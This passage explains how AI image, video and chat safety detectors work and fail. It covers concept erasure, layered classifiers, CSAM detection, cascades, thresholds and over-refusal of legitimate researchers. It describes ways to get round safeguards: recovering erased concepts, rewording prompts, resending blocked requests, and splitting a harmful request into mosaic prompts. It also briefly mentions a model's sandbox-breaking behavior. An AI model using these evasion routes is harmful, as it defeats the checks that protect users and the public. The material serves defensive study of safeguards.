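where $s_S$ sets the strength and $\lambda$ is a threshold. In the medium setting, $s_S$ is 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 0.01. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the estimates are 0.2 with the empty prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.6 with the unwanted text, and that $s_g$ is 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With safe latent diffusion, the difference of −0.1 is below the threshold, the weight is 1, and the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55. The step now moves this number the other way. If the unwanted text had given 0.1 instead, the weight would be 0 and the result would stay at 2.45.

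The software usually doesn't intervene in the first few steps, which determine most of the composition. The picture therefore keeps its general layout while the later steps change details such as clothing or wounds. Stronger settings start earlier and alter the picture more.

Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on 4,703 prompts that people had written for image generators. Many contained no explicit words but still tended to produce inappropriate pictures. According to automatic classifiers, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 39 percent with plain Stable Diffusion to 9 percent with the strongest setting. Steering can therefore reduce harm from prompts that a filter would miss. The operator doesn't learn that anything was wrong, though, because the user receives a milder picture and no component classifies the prompt or the picture as harmful.

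The network has to make three estimates per step instead of two, so denoising takes about 50 percent more computation. The steering happens in the software around the network, so people who run the model themselves can leave it out as easily as they can leave out the safety checker.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

*Concept erasure* moves the same idea into the weights. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the model and fine-tune a second copy. For an unwanted concept $c$, the frozen copy supplies the training target:

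$$L(\theta)=\Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\Big[\epsilon^{*}(x_t)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon^{*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon^{*}(x_t)\big)\Big]\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon^{*}$ is the frozen copy's estimate, with or without the concept as its prompt, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the estimate of the copy in training, and $\eta$ sets the strength. If the frozen copy estimates 0.2 without a prompt and 0.6 for "nudity", then with $\eta=1$ the target is 0.2 − (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.2. After training, the word "nudity" pushes the picture in the opposite direction. The method needs the concept's name but no nude pictures, because the frozen copy already contains the information.

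Developers can choose which layers to train. Changing only the cross-attention layers, where the text acts on the picture, ties the effect closely to the wording of the prompt, which suits an artist's name. Gandikota and colleagues recommend training the other layers for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Either way, the finished model needs no extra computation per picture, and every copy of the published file includes the change.

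Fine-tuning a diffusion model to erase a concept may not remove its ability to draw that concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning can either stop the prompt from guiding the model towards the concept or make the model unlikely to draw the concept at all. A model of the first kind passes a test that only prompts for the concept by name. The researchers therefore also gave erased models part of a picture to complete, altered the denoising path, and used a separate classifier to steer the models back towards the concept. These tests could bring out the erased concept in models that appeared to have lost it.

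Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, approached the same problem by taking existing pictures of an erased concept and working backwards to find starting noise from which the model would still produce them after the erasure. They found such noise, and it was not implausibly rare compared with the starting noise of ordinary pictures, so the information was evidently still in the weights.

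Erasure can also fail without any attack. In *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025), George and colleagues found that erased concepts return when someone fine-tunes the model, even on unrelated material. Circuit breakers in language models failed in the same way after training on Wikipedia articles. This matters for open image models because hobbyists routinely fine-tune them on a favorite style or character.

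Erasing a concept from an image generator can also damage concepts that nobody meant to remove. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) measures this damage with a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. It compares models after erasure on concepts that look like the target, usually occur with it, or are related in meaning. Images of these concepts became distorted or lost quality. In a product for medical illustration, erasing nudity could plausibly damage drawings of anatomy.

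*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that users could get around the erasure of an object by asking for a more specific kind of that object or by describing it in a composition. Attributes of the erased object also sometimes appeared on other objects in the picture. Erasure can therefore be too broad for some requests and too narrow for others in the same model.

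Most of these tests use objects and artistic styles, because researchers can recognize them automatically and avoid producing harmful pictures. The results may not apply exactly to gore or sexual content, but they still make it risky for a developer to rely on erasure alone, particularly for hate speech, which is loosely defined and has no single name to put into the formula.

### What each layer of a commercial system stops

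OpenAI's recent image products rely on detectors around the generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the first version of this setup, for GPT-4o's own image generation. GPT-4o is an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model, so the formulas for steering denoising don't apply to it directly.

The chat model can refuse a request before it calls the image tool. Text and image classifiers then check the prompt and can block it. After the image is generated, classifiers check it for child sexual abuse material. A multimodal reasoning model, which OpenAI trained on its content policies, also checks the image.

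OpenAI tested this arrangement with and without the chat model's refusals. It used conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards, artificial conversations written for the same purpose, and prompts meant to reflect real use. The table shows error rates calculated from OpenAI's scores. Each cell gives the rate with filters only, then with filters and refusals.

| Test | Unsafe output | Permitted requests refused |
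|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% / 2.9% | 5.9% / 14.4% |
| Artificial conversations | 3.1% / 2.5% | 10.1% / 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% / 6.8% | 0.4% / 0.7% |

In the first test, refusals removed about a third of the unsafe outputs that the filters had missed, but more than doubled the share of permitted requests that failed. In the real-world scenarios, they had very little effect on either measure. The unsafe rate in those scenarios was about 7 percent, but OpenAI chose the examples from across its safety categories, so the rate doesn't show how often ordinary pictures are harmful.

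The addendum also gives figures for a classifier that checks uploaded photographs. At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit photorealistic pictures of children, so the system had to tell children from adults. On a test set of almost 4,000 images, the classifier recognized 97 percent of the photorealistic children, and 80 percent of the images it gave that label were labeled correctly. It recognized 77.6 percent of the photorealistic adults. OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children, accepting that some young-looking adults might be unable to edit their own portraits in order to miss fewer children.

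OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives separate figures for the prompt and image layers. The company wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and let the generator make them, then checked whether either layer would have stopped each picture. An automated grader judged every picture ten times and took the consensus. The "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing, produced so few forbidden pictures at first that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

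| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations caught only by the prompt layer | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Violations caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
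| Violations caught by neither | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, the image layer alone would have let 87 forbidden pictures through, but the prompt layer caught 60 of them. The prompt layer also saves computation because a blocked prompt never reaches the generator, though its score of 77.2 percent would be poor without the image layer.

Both layers caught a smaller share of violations in thinking mode. They missed one in eight, compared with one in 25 in standard mode. But violations that got past the safeguards made up about the same share of all pictures, 0.8 percent compared with 0.9 percent. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture where possible, so far fewer violations reach the detectors. The remaining violations are probably less obvious, which would explain the lower detection rates. A detector's recall therefore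 depends on the generator it is used with, and can fall when another part of the system improves.

The recall figures also depend on the grader. If the grader labeled a forbidden picture harmless, the picture counts as safe, whether or not the detectors flagged it. OpenAI built both the grader and the detectors, and if they miss the same kinds of forbidden pictures, the real recall is lower than reported.

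For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports outcomes for the whole system instead of each layer. It tested two models, Sunburst and Flare. An unsafe picture got through for 1.09 percent of the adversarial prompts with Sunburst and 1.41 percent with Flare, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. None of these differences is statistically significant. The 1.64 percent is higher than the 0.9 percent in the earlier card, which shows how much these rates depend on the prompts and the testing method.

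The results for Sunburst vary a lot by subject:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Blocking provided nearly all the protection against sexual content. For hate, the generator usually turned the request into something harmless, so the filters had much less to block. Protection was weakest for wrongdoing, where about one unsafe picture got through for every four blocks, compared with about one for every 170 for sexual content. The percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, seven of which would have led to an unsafe picture, so the exact rate is uncertain.

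Some pictures are harmful because of the information in them. For Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess pictures such as infographics about making toxins. The expert found a few accurate enough that they could help a novice. In response, OpenAI adapted its biological safety policy for images, and its reasoning model applies this version to all inputs and outputs. OpenAI tested the model on 772 pictures of this kind and says its recall and precision are comparable to those of its text filters, but gives no numbers.

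Neither of the 2026 cards reports how often the system refuses permitted requests, although the 2025 addendum did. The omission matters because a system that blocked every prompt would score perfectly on both of the newer tests.

### From pictures to video

A video detector has to examine many frames and often a soundtrack. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second contains 240 frames. Checking one frame per second reduces the work to ten frames, but a forbidden image that appears for half a second can fall between two checks. Some harm isn't visible in any single frame. A hand on a shoulder in one frame and a person on the floor in another may show a rescue or an assault, depending on what happens in between.

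The *Sora 2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a pipeline for the video model much like the one for images. Classifiers check the prompt, frames of the finished video, a transcript of the audio and a text description of the scene, and a reasoning model can block the result. At launch, users couldn't submit existing videos for editing, and the system blocked depictions of real people unless they had agreed to appear through a consent feature. OpenAI published results by category for the whole system, but not for each layer.

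Runway, another developer of video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it checks its training data with hash matching, child-safety classifiers and moderation by language models to avoid training on sexual content involving minors or adults. Excluding adult material may also reduce the risk of abuse images, because a generator can combine things it learned separately, such as what children look like and what sexual acts look like. Runway gives no figures for how much each method removes.

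### Known images and new ones

To detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), developers combine two kinds of detector that fail in different ways. One is *hash matching*, which compares a picture's fingerprint with those of material that experts have already identified. An ordinary file checksum changes completely when someone resizes or resaves a picture, so OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers recommends perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly.

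PDQ, a perceptual hashing algorithm that Meta released as open source, turns a picture into a 256-bit hash. Software counts the bits that differ between two hashes and commonly treats up to 31 differences as a match. A resaved copy might differ from the original in 10 bits, so it would match. Two unrelated pictures differ in about half of the bits, or 128, so false matches are rare.

The lists come from organizations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, NCMEC also has a list of known AI-generated abuse images. Hash matching is useful for checking uploads and training data, but it catches almost nothing in a generator's output because each generated picture is new and not yet on any list.

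A classifier estimates from a picture's visible content whether it is abusive, so it can find new material, but it makes more mistakes than matching against verified pictures. OpenAI used both methods in GPT-4o's image generator and treated their results differently. It compared all uploads with known abuse material using Safer, a product of the child-safety organization Thorn. It rejected confirmed matches, reported them to NCMEC and banned the account. Thorn's classifier checked both uploads and generated pictures for new material. For possible abuse in ChatGPT more broadly, OpenAI says human experts review content only after a classifier flags it.

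On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced its own classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Vetted organizations can use it for free. It gives each picture a risk score and separately signals whether the material may be AI-generated, which could help investigators decide which cases may involve a real child who needs to be found. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that applicants must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. ROOST provides a free tool that does both.

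Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in OpenAI's own early tests, reviewers would have to look at 48 percent fewer images than with the company's existing system to find about the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also says that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this is the same result in another form. If the old system flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, nearly doubling the abusive share from 20 to 38 percent.

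The 48 percent refers to all flagged images, not to false alarms. In this example, false alarms would fall by 60 percent, from 800 to 320. The real reduction depends on how accurate the old system was. The comparison also leaves out images that both systems miss.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from three early partners. At fal, a company that hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases with drawings or animations that sexualize children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first figure measures precision, the second measures recall, and the third also depends on the company's rules for banning people, so the three can't be combined into one measure of quality.

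OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier on the same day. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that companies were widely using child-safety classifiers with almost no public information about their performance. Some of the same researchers later praised the new card's detail on precision and recall but pointed out a serious gap in the results (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*).

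The classifier's main signal flagged 61.3 percent of the abusive images with victims labeled Black in the test data, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed 38.7 percent of the images with Black victims, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. The gap may differ in practice if the test set, which OpenAI built with NCMEC, does not closely resemble real cases.

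Rodriguez and colleagues see no way to tell whether competing classifiers do better, since their developers haven't published comparable figures. They expect similar gaps elsewhere, because researchers have found them in text moderation and other image filters. A company that adopts the classifier can't correct the gap simply by lowering the threshold, because that would also flag more harmless pictures of every group. But hash matching doesn't rely on a classifier, so it can catch some already listed images that the classifier misses.

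## Combining detectors and setting the threshold

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if harmful exchanges are rare enough. Suppose a chatbot handles one million exchanges and 100 of them are harmful. A detector with a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent flags 95 of the harmful exchanges. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 8.7 percent.

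In general, if a share $\pi$ of all exchanges is harmful, a detector with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$ has the precision

$$P=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

Better recall barely improves precision here. A detector that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would still have a precision of only 9.1 percent. To make half of the flags correct, the operator would have to lower the false positive rate to about 0.0095 percent, or one in roughly 10,500 harmless exchanges.

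### Sending suspicious cases to a second detector

A cascade runs a detector that needs little compute on all traffic and one that needs more only on the suspicious cases. Suppose the operator in the example adds a low-compute detector with a low threshold ahead of the original one. The added detector sends the original 5.5 percent of the traffic, or 55,000 exchanges, including 99 of the 100 harmful ones.

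| | Harmful exchanges caught | Wrong flags | Precision | Runs of the costly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly detector on all traffic | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade, unrelated false alarms | 94 | 55 | 63% | 55,000 |
| Cascade, shared false alarms | 94 | 1,000 | 8.6% | 55,000 |

In the second row, the cascade's second detector, which uses more computation than the first, wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless exchanges it receives, the same share as in ordinary traffic. In the third row, the first detector also flags every harmless exchange that the second would wrongly flag. The cascade saves the same amount of computation in both cases, but it improves precision only if the first detector clears exchanges that the second would have wrongly flagged. The cascade also misses any harmful exchange that the first detector clears, so designers set the first detector's threshold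 low.

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If $f(x)$ is the probe's score for prompt $x$, and $\mathrm{LM}(x)$ is a language model's verdict, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the decision is

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f(x)\le\tau_1\\ \mathrm{LM}(x) & \text{if } \tau_1<f(x)<\tau_2\\ 1 & \text{if } f(x)\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

With thresholds of −3 and 4, for example, a prompt that scores −5 passes and one that scores 6 is flagged immediately. Only prompts that score between the thresholds go to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends it more prompts, which takes more compute.

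The researchers combined a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error was lowest when about 8 percent of cases went to Flash, and it was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. The selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64 percent and Flash has 2.04 percent, so sending a random 8 percent of cases to Flash would give about 2.59 percent, little better than the probe alone. The combination does better because the probe is unsure in the cases it tends to get wrong. Sending more than about 8 percent of cases to Flash made the error rise again.

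The evidence for this gain is weak. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also picked the best point from the test results, which slightly favors the cascade. But they consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter.

They also report that a cascade beats Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs almost nothing, so sending 8 percent of cases to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The one-fiftieth figure therefore probably comes from a setting that sends only about 2 percent.

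Using a larger model as the second detector did not improve results. Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the cost estimate left out Pro's reasoning tokens.

An operator whose budget falls between two pairs of thresholds could switch between them at random. Kramár and colleagues warn that this may be unwise when defending against misuse, because a user could resend a blocked request until it happens to get through.

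### The value judgment in the error weights

To set a threshold, an operator has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Kramár and colleagues express this decision as a weighted average of error rates:

$$E=\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

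These weights seem to treat a blocked coding question as ten times worse than a missed cyberattack. But they apply to rates, and harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In a million prompts, one percentage point of false alarms then means about 10,000 blocked users, and one percentage point of misses means a single missed attack. The implied cost of one miss, measured in false alarms, is

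$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}}=\frac{w_{\text{miss}}}{w_{\text{false alarm}}}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}=\frac{5}{50}\times\frac{0.9999}{0.0001}\approx 1{,}000$$

So under these weights, one missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 blocked users. If only one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, the figure would be 10,000 under the same weights. By the 1,000-to-1 standard, the detector in the opening example is well worth running despite its low precision, because it wrongly flags only about 11 exchanges for each harmful one it catches.

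The weight for hard negatives reflects the researchers' judgment that it is acceptable to occasionally block users who ask harmless security questions. If there is one such question for every 25 ordinary prompts, each blocked person counts equally, but if there are more, a blocked security engineer counts for less than a blocked programmer.

However, the weight of 2 affected only the final score and not the threshold, because the researchers chose the threshold on validation data that contained ordinary prompts and short attacks but no hard negatives. An operator who copied this procedure would set the threshold without checking how often it blocks security professionals.

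The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, which, under the same assumption, counts one missed attack as heavily as about 200 false alarms. They changed the weight after seeing how many attacks got through. The table shows the effect of this change on their selected probe design.

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
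| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Very long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |

The higher weight roughly halves misses on short attacks but more than triples false alarms on both kinds of harmless prompt. The choice between the columns depends on how much damage a missed attack does, which no test of the probe can measure.

### Four versions of Anthropic's classifiers

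Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems that protect Claude models from requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first uses separate input and output classifiers, the second uses the exchange classifier that replaced them, and the other two are cascades. Each system's computation is given relative to the first.

| System | Relative computation | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
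|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

In the first cascade, the first stage is a model about a third as large and costly as the second, which is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10 percent of traffic to the second stage.

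If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the first stage costs about 0.33 and the second, run on a tenth of the traffic, costs 0.1. The first stage therefore accounts for 77 percent of the total cost of 0.43, the same share the researchers report.

The cascade uses 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but most of that reduction comes from the newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient pipeline, which would have cut computation threefold without any cascade. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The computation figures in the previous paragraph imply a factor of 2.3, so the rounded figures are not exactly consistent.

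The first stage took most of the computation, so the next step was to replace it with a linear probe, which passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. If running that classifier on all traffic would take 50 units of computation on the table's scale, a third of the exchange classifier's 150, then running it on 5.5 percent would take about 2.8. The reported figure is 3.5.

The percentages in the table are not shares of the generator's computation. If the first system adds about 23.7 percent to the generator's computation, as the 2025 classifiers of Sharma and colleagues did, the last system adds less than 1 percent.

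The last system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent is about a third lower than the 0.073 percent of the system in the first row of the table, which is Anthropic's later version of its 2025 two-classifier design. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare it with the original 2025 system's rate of 0.38 percent, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. That system used different classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. The last system refuses over a third more often than the first cascade but uses one-eighth of the computation.

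These rates also come from different periods and different protected models. The researchers measured the last system's rate in a *shadow deployment* in December 2025, in which the detector scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores.

A refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate. At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, the system flags 500 exchanges in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the opening example, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct. The paper doesn't report the true number of harmful exchanges, so the system's precision in production is unknown.

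The lower vulnerability rate in the last row is also uncertain, because it comes from one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts. At the first cascade's rate, the expected number of successful attacks would have been 1.7.

### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

In the last system, the second stage doesn't overrule the probe. For every exchange that reaches it, the software combines the two raw scores:

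$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose a harmful exchange gets +3 from the probe and −1 from the classifier. The combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, so with a threshold of 0 the system flags it, even though the classifier alone would have missed it. A harmless exchange that gets +2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier has a combined score of 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and passes, although the probe alone would have flagged it.

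Averaging helps more if the detectors make different mistakes. If the random errors in two scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the error in their average has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two detectors reduces the variance by 35 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.3, but by only 5 percent when the correlation is 0.9. The second detector adds nothing if it always makes the same errors as the first.

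Cunningham and colleagues tested this on their collection of human jailbreak attempts. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked the attempts less similarly than two external classifiers did. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier missed the fewest attacks, clearly fewer than either missed alone, while combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

A plausible reason is that both external classifiers use the text as input, while the probe uses the generator's activations. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so differences in training data can't explain the result.

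The combination works because the probe is nearly as accurate as the Haiku-based classifier, as well as having low agreement with it. Low agreement alone isn't enough, since a detector that gave random scores would also have low agreement with the classifier. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which can make the results look better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well.

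The test measured agreement on attacks, so it provides more evidence about misses than about false alarms. The evidence for harmless traffic is only indirect. The full system flagged fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passed on in production.

### Detectors in use in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the same design for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a trained classifier, and the final decision combines both results. Anthropic trained the classifiers on forbidden exchanges and repeatedly added attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out largely by itself, because these can enable large-scale abuse. For chemical and biological weapons, the card lists real-time classifiers with exemptions for approved users.

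Anthropic also uses a detector that doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes how the company asks Claude, right after an answer, to assess whether the conversation was harmful. The assessment, which users don't see, can include a reason, a category, a priority and whether Claude refused.

On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment found 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. The first two figures measure agreement with another detector, so the true recall may be lower. In the opening example, a 1 percent false positive rate would mean about 10,000 wrong flags and a precision below 1 percent. That precision is too low for any product to refuse users based on these flags, but they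 can help investigators decide where to look first.

OpenAI also uses cascades. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent describe a fast first classifier that looks for sensitive topics, such as biology, and triggers a second check that takes more computation. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get forbidden answers. A topic filter is easier to build, and its false alarms only waste computation as long as the second stage makes the final decision. But in a product for biologists, it would send nearly everything to the second stage and save very little computation.

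OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) requires the language model GPT-6 Astra to have safeguards against malicious users because the model reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

Besides the probes in its public Gemini products, Google (2026) reports using automated systems and human review to detect misuse after a launch.

### Who is wrongly refused

People whose legitimate work resembles misuse trigger most of the false alarms. They can also face blocks that false positive rates don't count. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, along with penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

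Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By this definition, a microbiologist's harmless question isn't a false positive if it is blocked under a deliberately broad rule. The published false-positive rate could therefore drop to zero while the classifier still blocked her questions.

A detector that blocks less often isn't necessarily more accurate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5: The System Card* (2026), reports Anthropic's claim that the classifiers on Opus 5 would trigger 85 percent less often than before. On FrontierBench, a test of a model's abilities, the share of tasks that triggered them fell from 42 to 5 percent. But Anthropic had also changed the rules to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which may explain some of the drop.

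Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security. Blocks fell by about 60 percent for cybersecurity and 40 percent for biology. If all blocks fall into these two categories, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's were for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. It gives only relative figures, so the number of people still wrongly refused is unknown.

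More capable models call for a stricter threshold because a missed detection can do more damage. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a similar margin as temporary while the company works to reduce false positives.

An operator can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Security and life-science organizations can apply for access with fewer blocks. In effect, this gives verified users a different threshold, which makes sense because harmful requests should be rarer among them. Applying for access does little for students or independent researchers without an organization to vouch for them.

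Developers also test whether the model itself refuses too often. Anthropic says that Opus 5 has one of the lowest refusal rates on harmless requests of any recent model and that Opus 5.5 rarely refuses them. Users can still get many refusals if a separate classifier blocks their requests.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Moving a threshold reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other, so if the claim holds, Astra is better than Sol at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

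Such results can go out of date quickly. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester, seconds0, measured how often Fable 5's classifier blocked harmless academic questions. seconds0 warns that the rates could change because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

An average can also hide who is affected. Hao and colleagues warned in 2023 that moderation systems may penalize content about marginalized groups more than other content, because they learn demeaning associations from their training data. They propose comparing how often a system fails on prompts that name a group and on prompts that don't. With an absolute value added, the condition is

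$$\lvert r_{\text{unspecified}}-r_{\text{specified}}\rvert\le d$$

where each $r$ is a failure rate and $d$ is the largest difference that the operator accepts. Without the absolute value, which the original formula lacks, a system that failed far more often for the named group would pass.

Suppose an image generator blocks 2 percent of harmless prompts for "a couple at their wedding" and 7 percent of those for "a lesbian couple at their wedding". If one in 50 of these prompts mentions a lesbian couple, the overall rate is 2.1 percent, and someone who checks only that rate would miss the problem. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce both rates but let more harmful images through. Training the detector on more harmless examples that mention the group addresses the cause more directly.

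Hao and colleagues also suggest swapping one group for another in the same prompt, such as "male CEO" and "female CEO", and comparing the results. This works only if the swap doesn't change how harmful the prompt is. Bias against a dialect is harder to test for, because there is no single word to swap. The operator needs the same harmless messages in both varieties of the language, and people who understand both well enough to confirm that the messages mean the same thing.

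## What detectors miss

Some harmful content gets through wherever the operator sets the threshold. The harm may depend on what the user does with an answer, or arise only from several answers together. The input may be unlike anything in the detector's training data, or someone may be trying to evade the detector. Better engineering helps most with unfamiliar input. When the harm depends on the user's purpose or on other requests, the operator needs information that isn't in the text being checked.

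### The same question from different people

An administrator and someone planning a break-in can both ask which settings make a mail server insecure. If they type the same sentence, a text detector gives both requests the same score. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks for their probes partly because legitimate and malicious requests overlap in this way.

If 1,000 people send the same question and ten of them mean harm, the operator can either answer everyone or refuse everyone, including the 990 who mean no harm. A better detector may estimate more accurately what share of the senders mean harm, but it can't identify which ones do.

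Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, express this trade-off mathematically. They measure how much a conversation with the model helps someone answer a forbidden question. If the person gives the correct answer a probability of $p_0$ before the conversation and $p_1$ after it, the leak is

$$L=p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10 to 90 percent gives a leak of 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent is also ninefold, but it gives a leak of only 0.02 because the person still doesn't know the answer.

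The researchers then construct a defense that keeps the expected leak per question below a limit $\varepsilon$. It returns the model's answer with probability $t$ and an empty answer otherwise:

$$t=\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}},\,1\right)$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the largest expected leak that any single question could cause. If it is 1.2 and the operator accepts a leak of 0.3, then $t$ is 0.25, and honest users also get only a quarter of their answers. The researchers prove that, roughly, the closer an honest user's question is to the forbidden one, the less that user can learn under any defense that bounds the leak in this way. The defense is mainly theoretical, because the operator would have to know the worst leak over all possible questions and all users' prior knowledge.

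Better engineering can't remove this failure. The operator has to learn something about the user, as Anthropic does when it verifies security and life-science organizations and gives them access with fewer blocks.

### Harm spread over several requests

A harmful result can be made from parts that are each harmless. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call requests for such parts "mosaic prompts". They credit Isaac Asimov with a similar idea. In his fiction, robots forbidden to harm humans poison someone together, because each performs a step that seems innocent to it.

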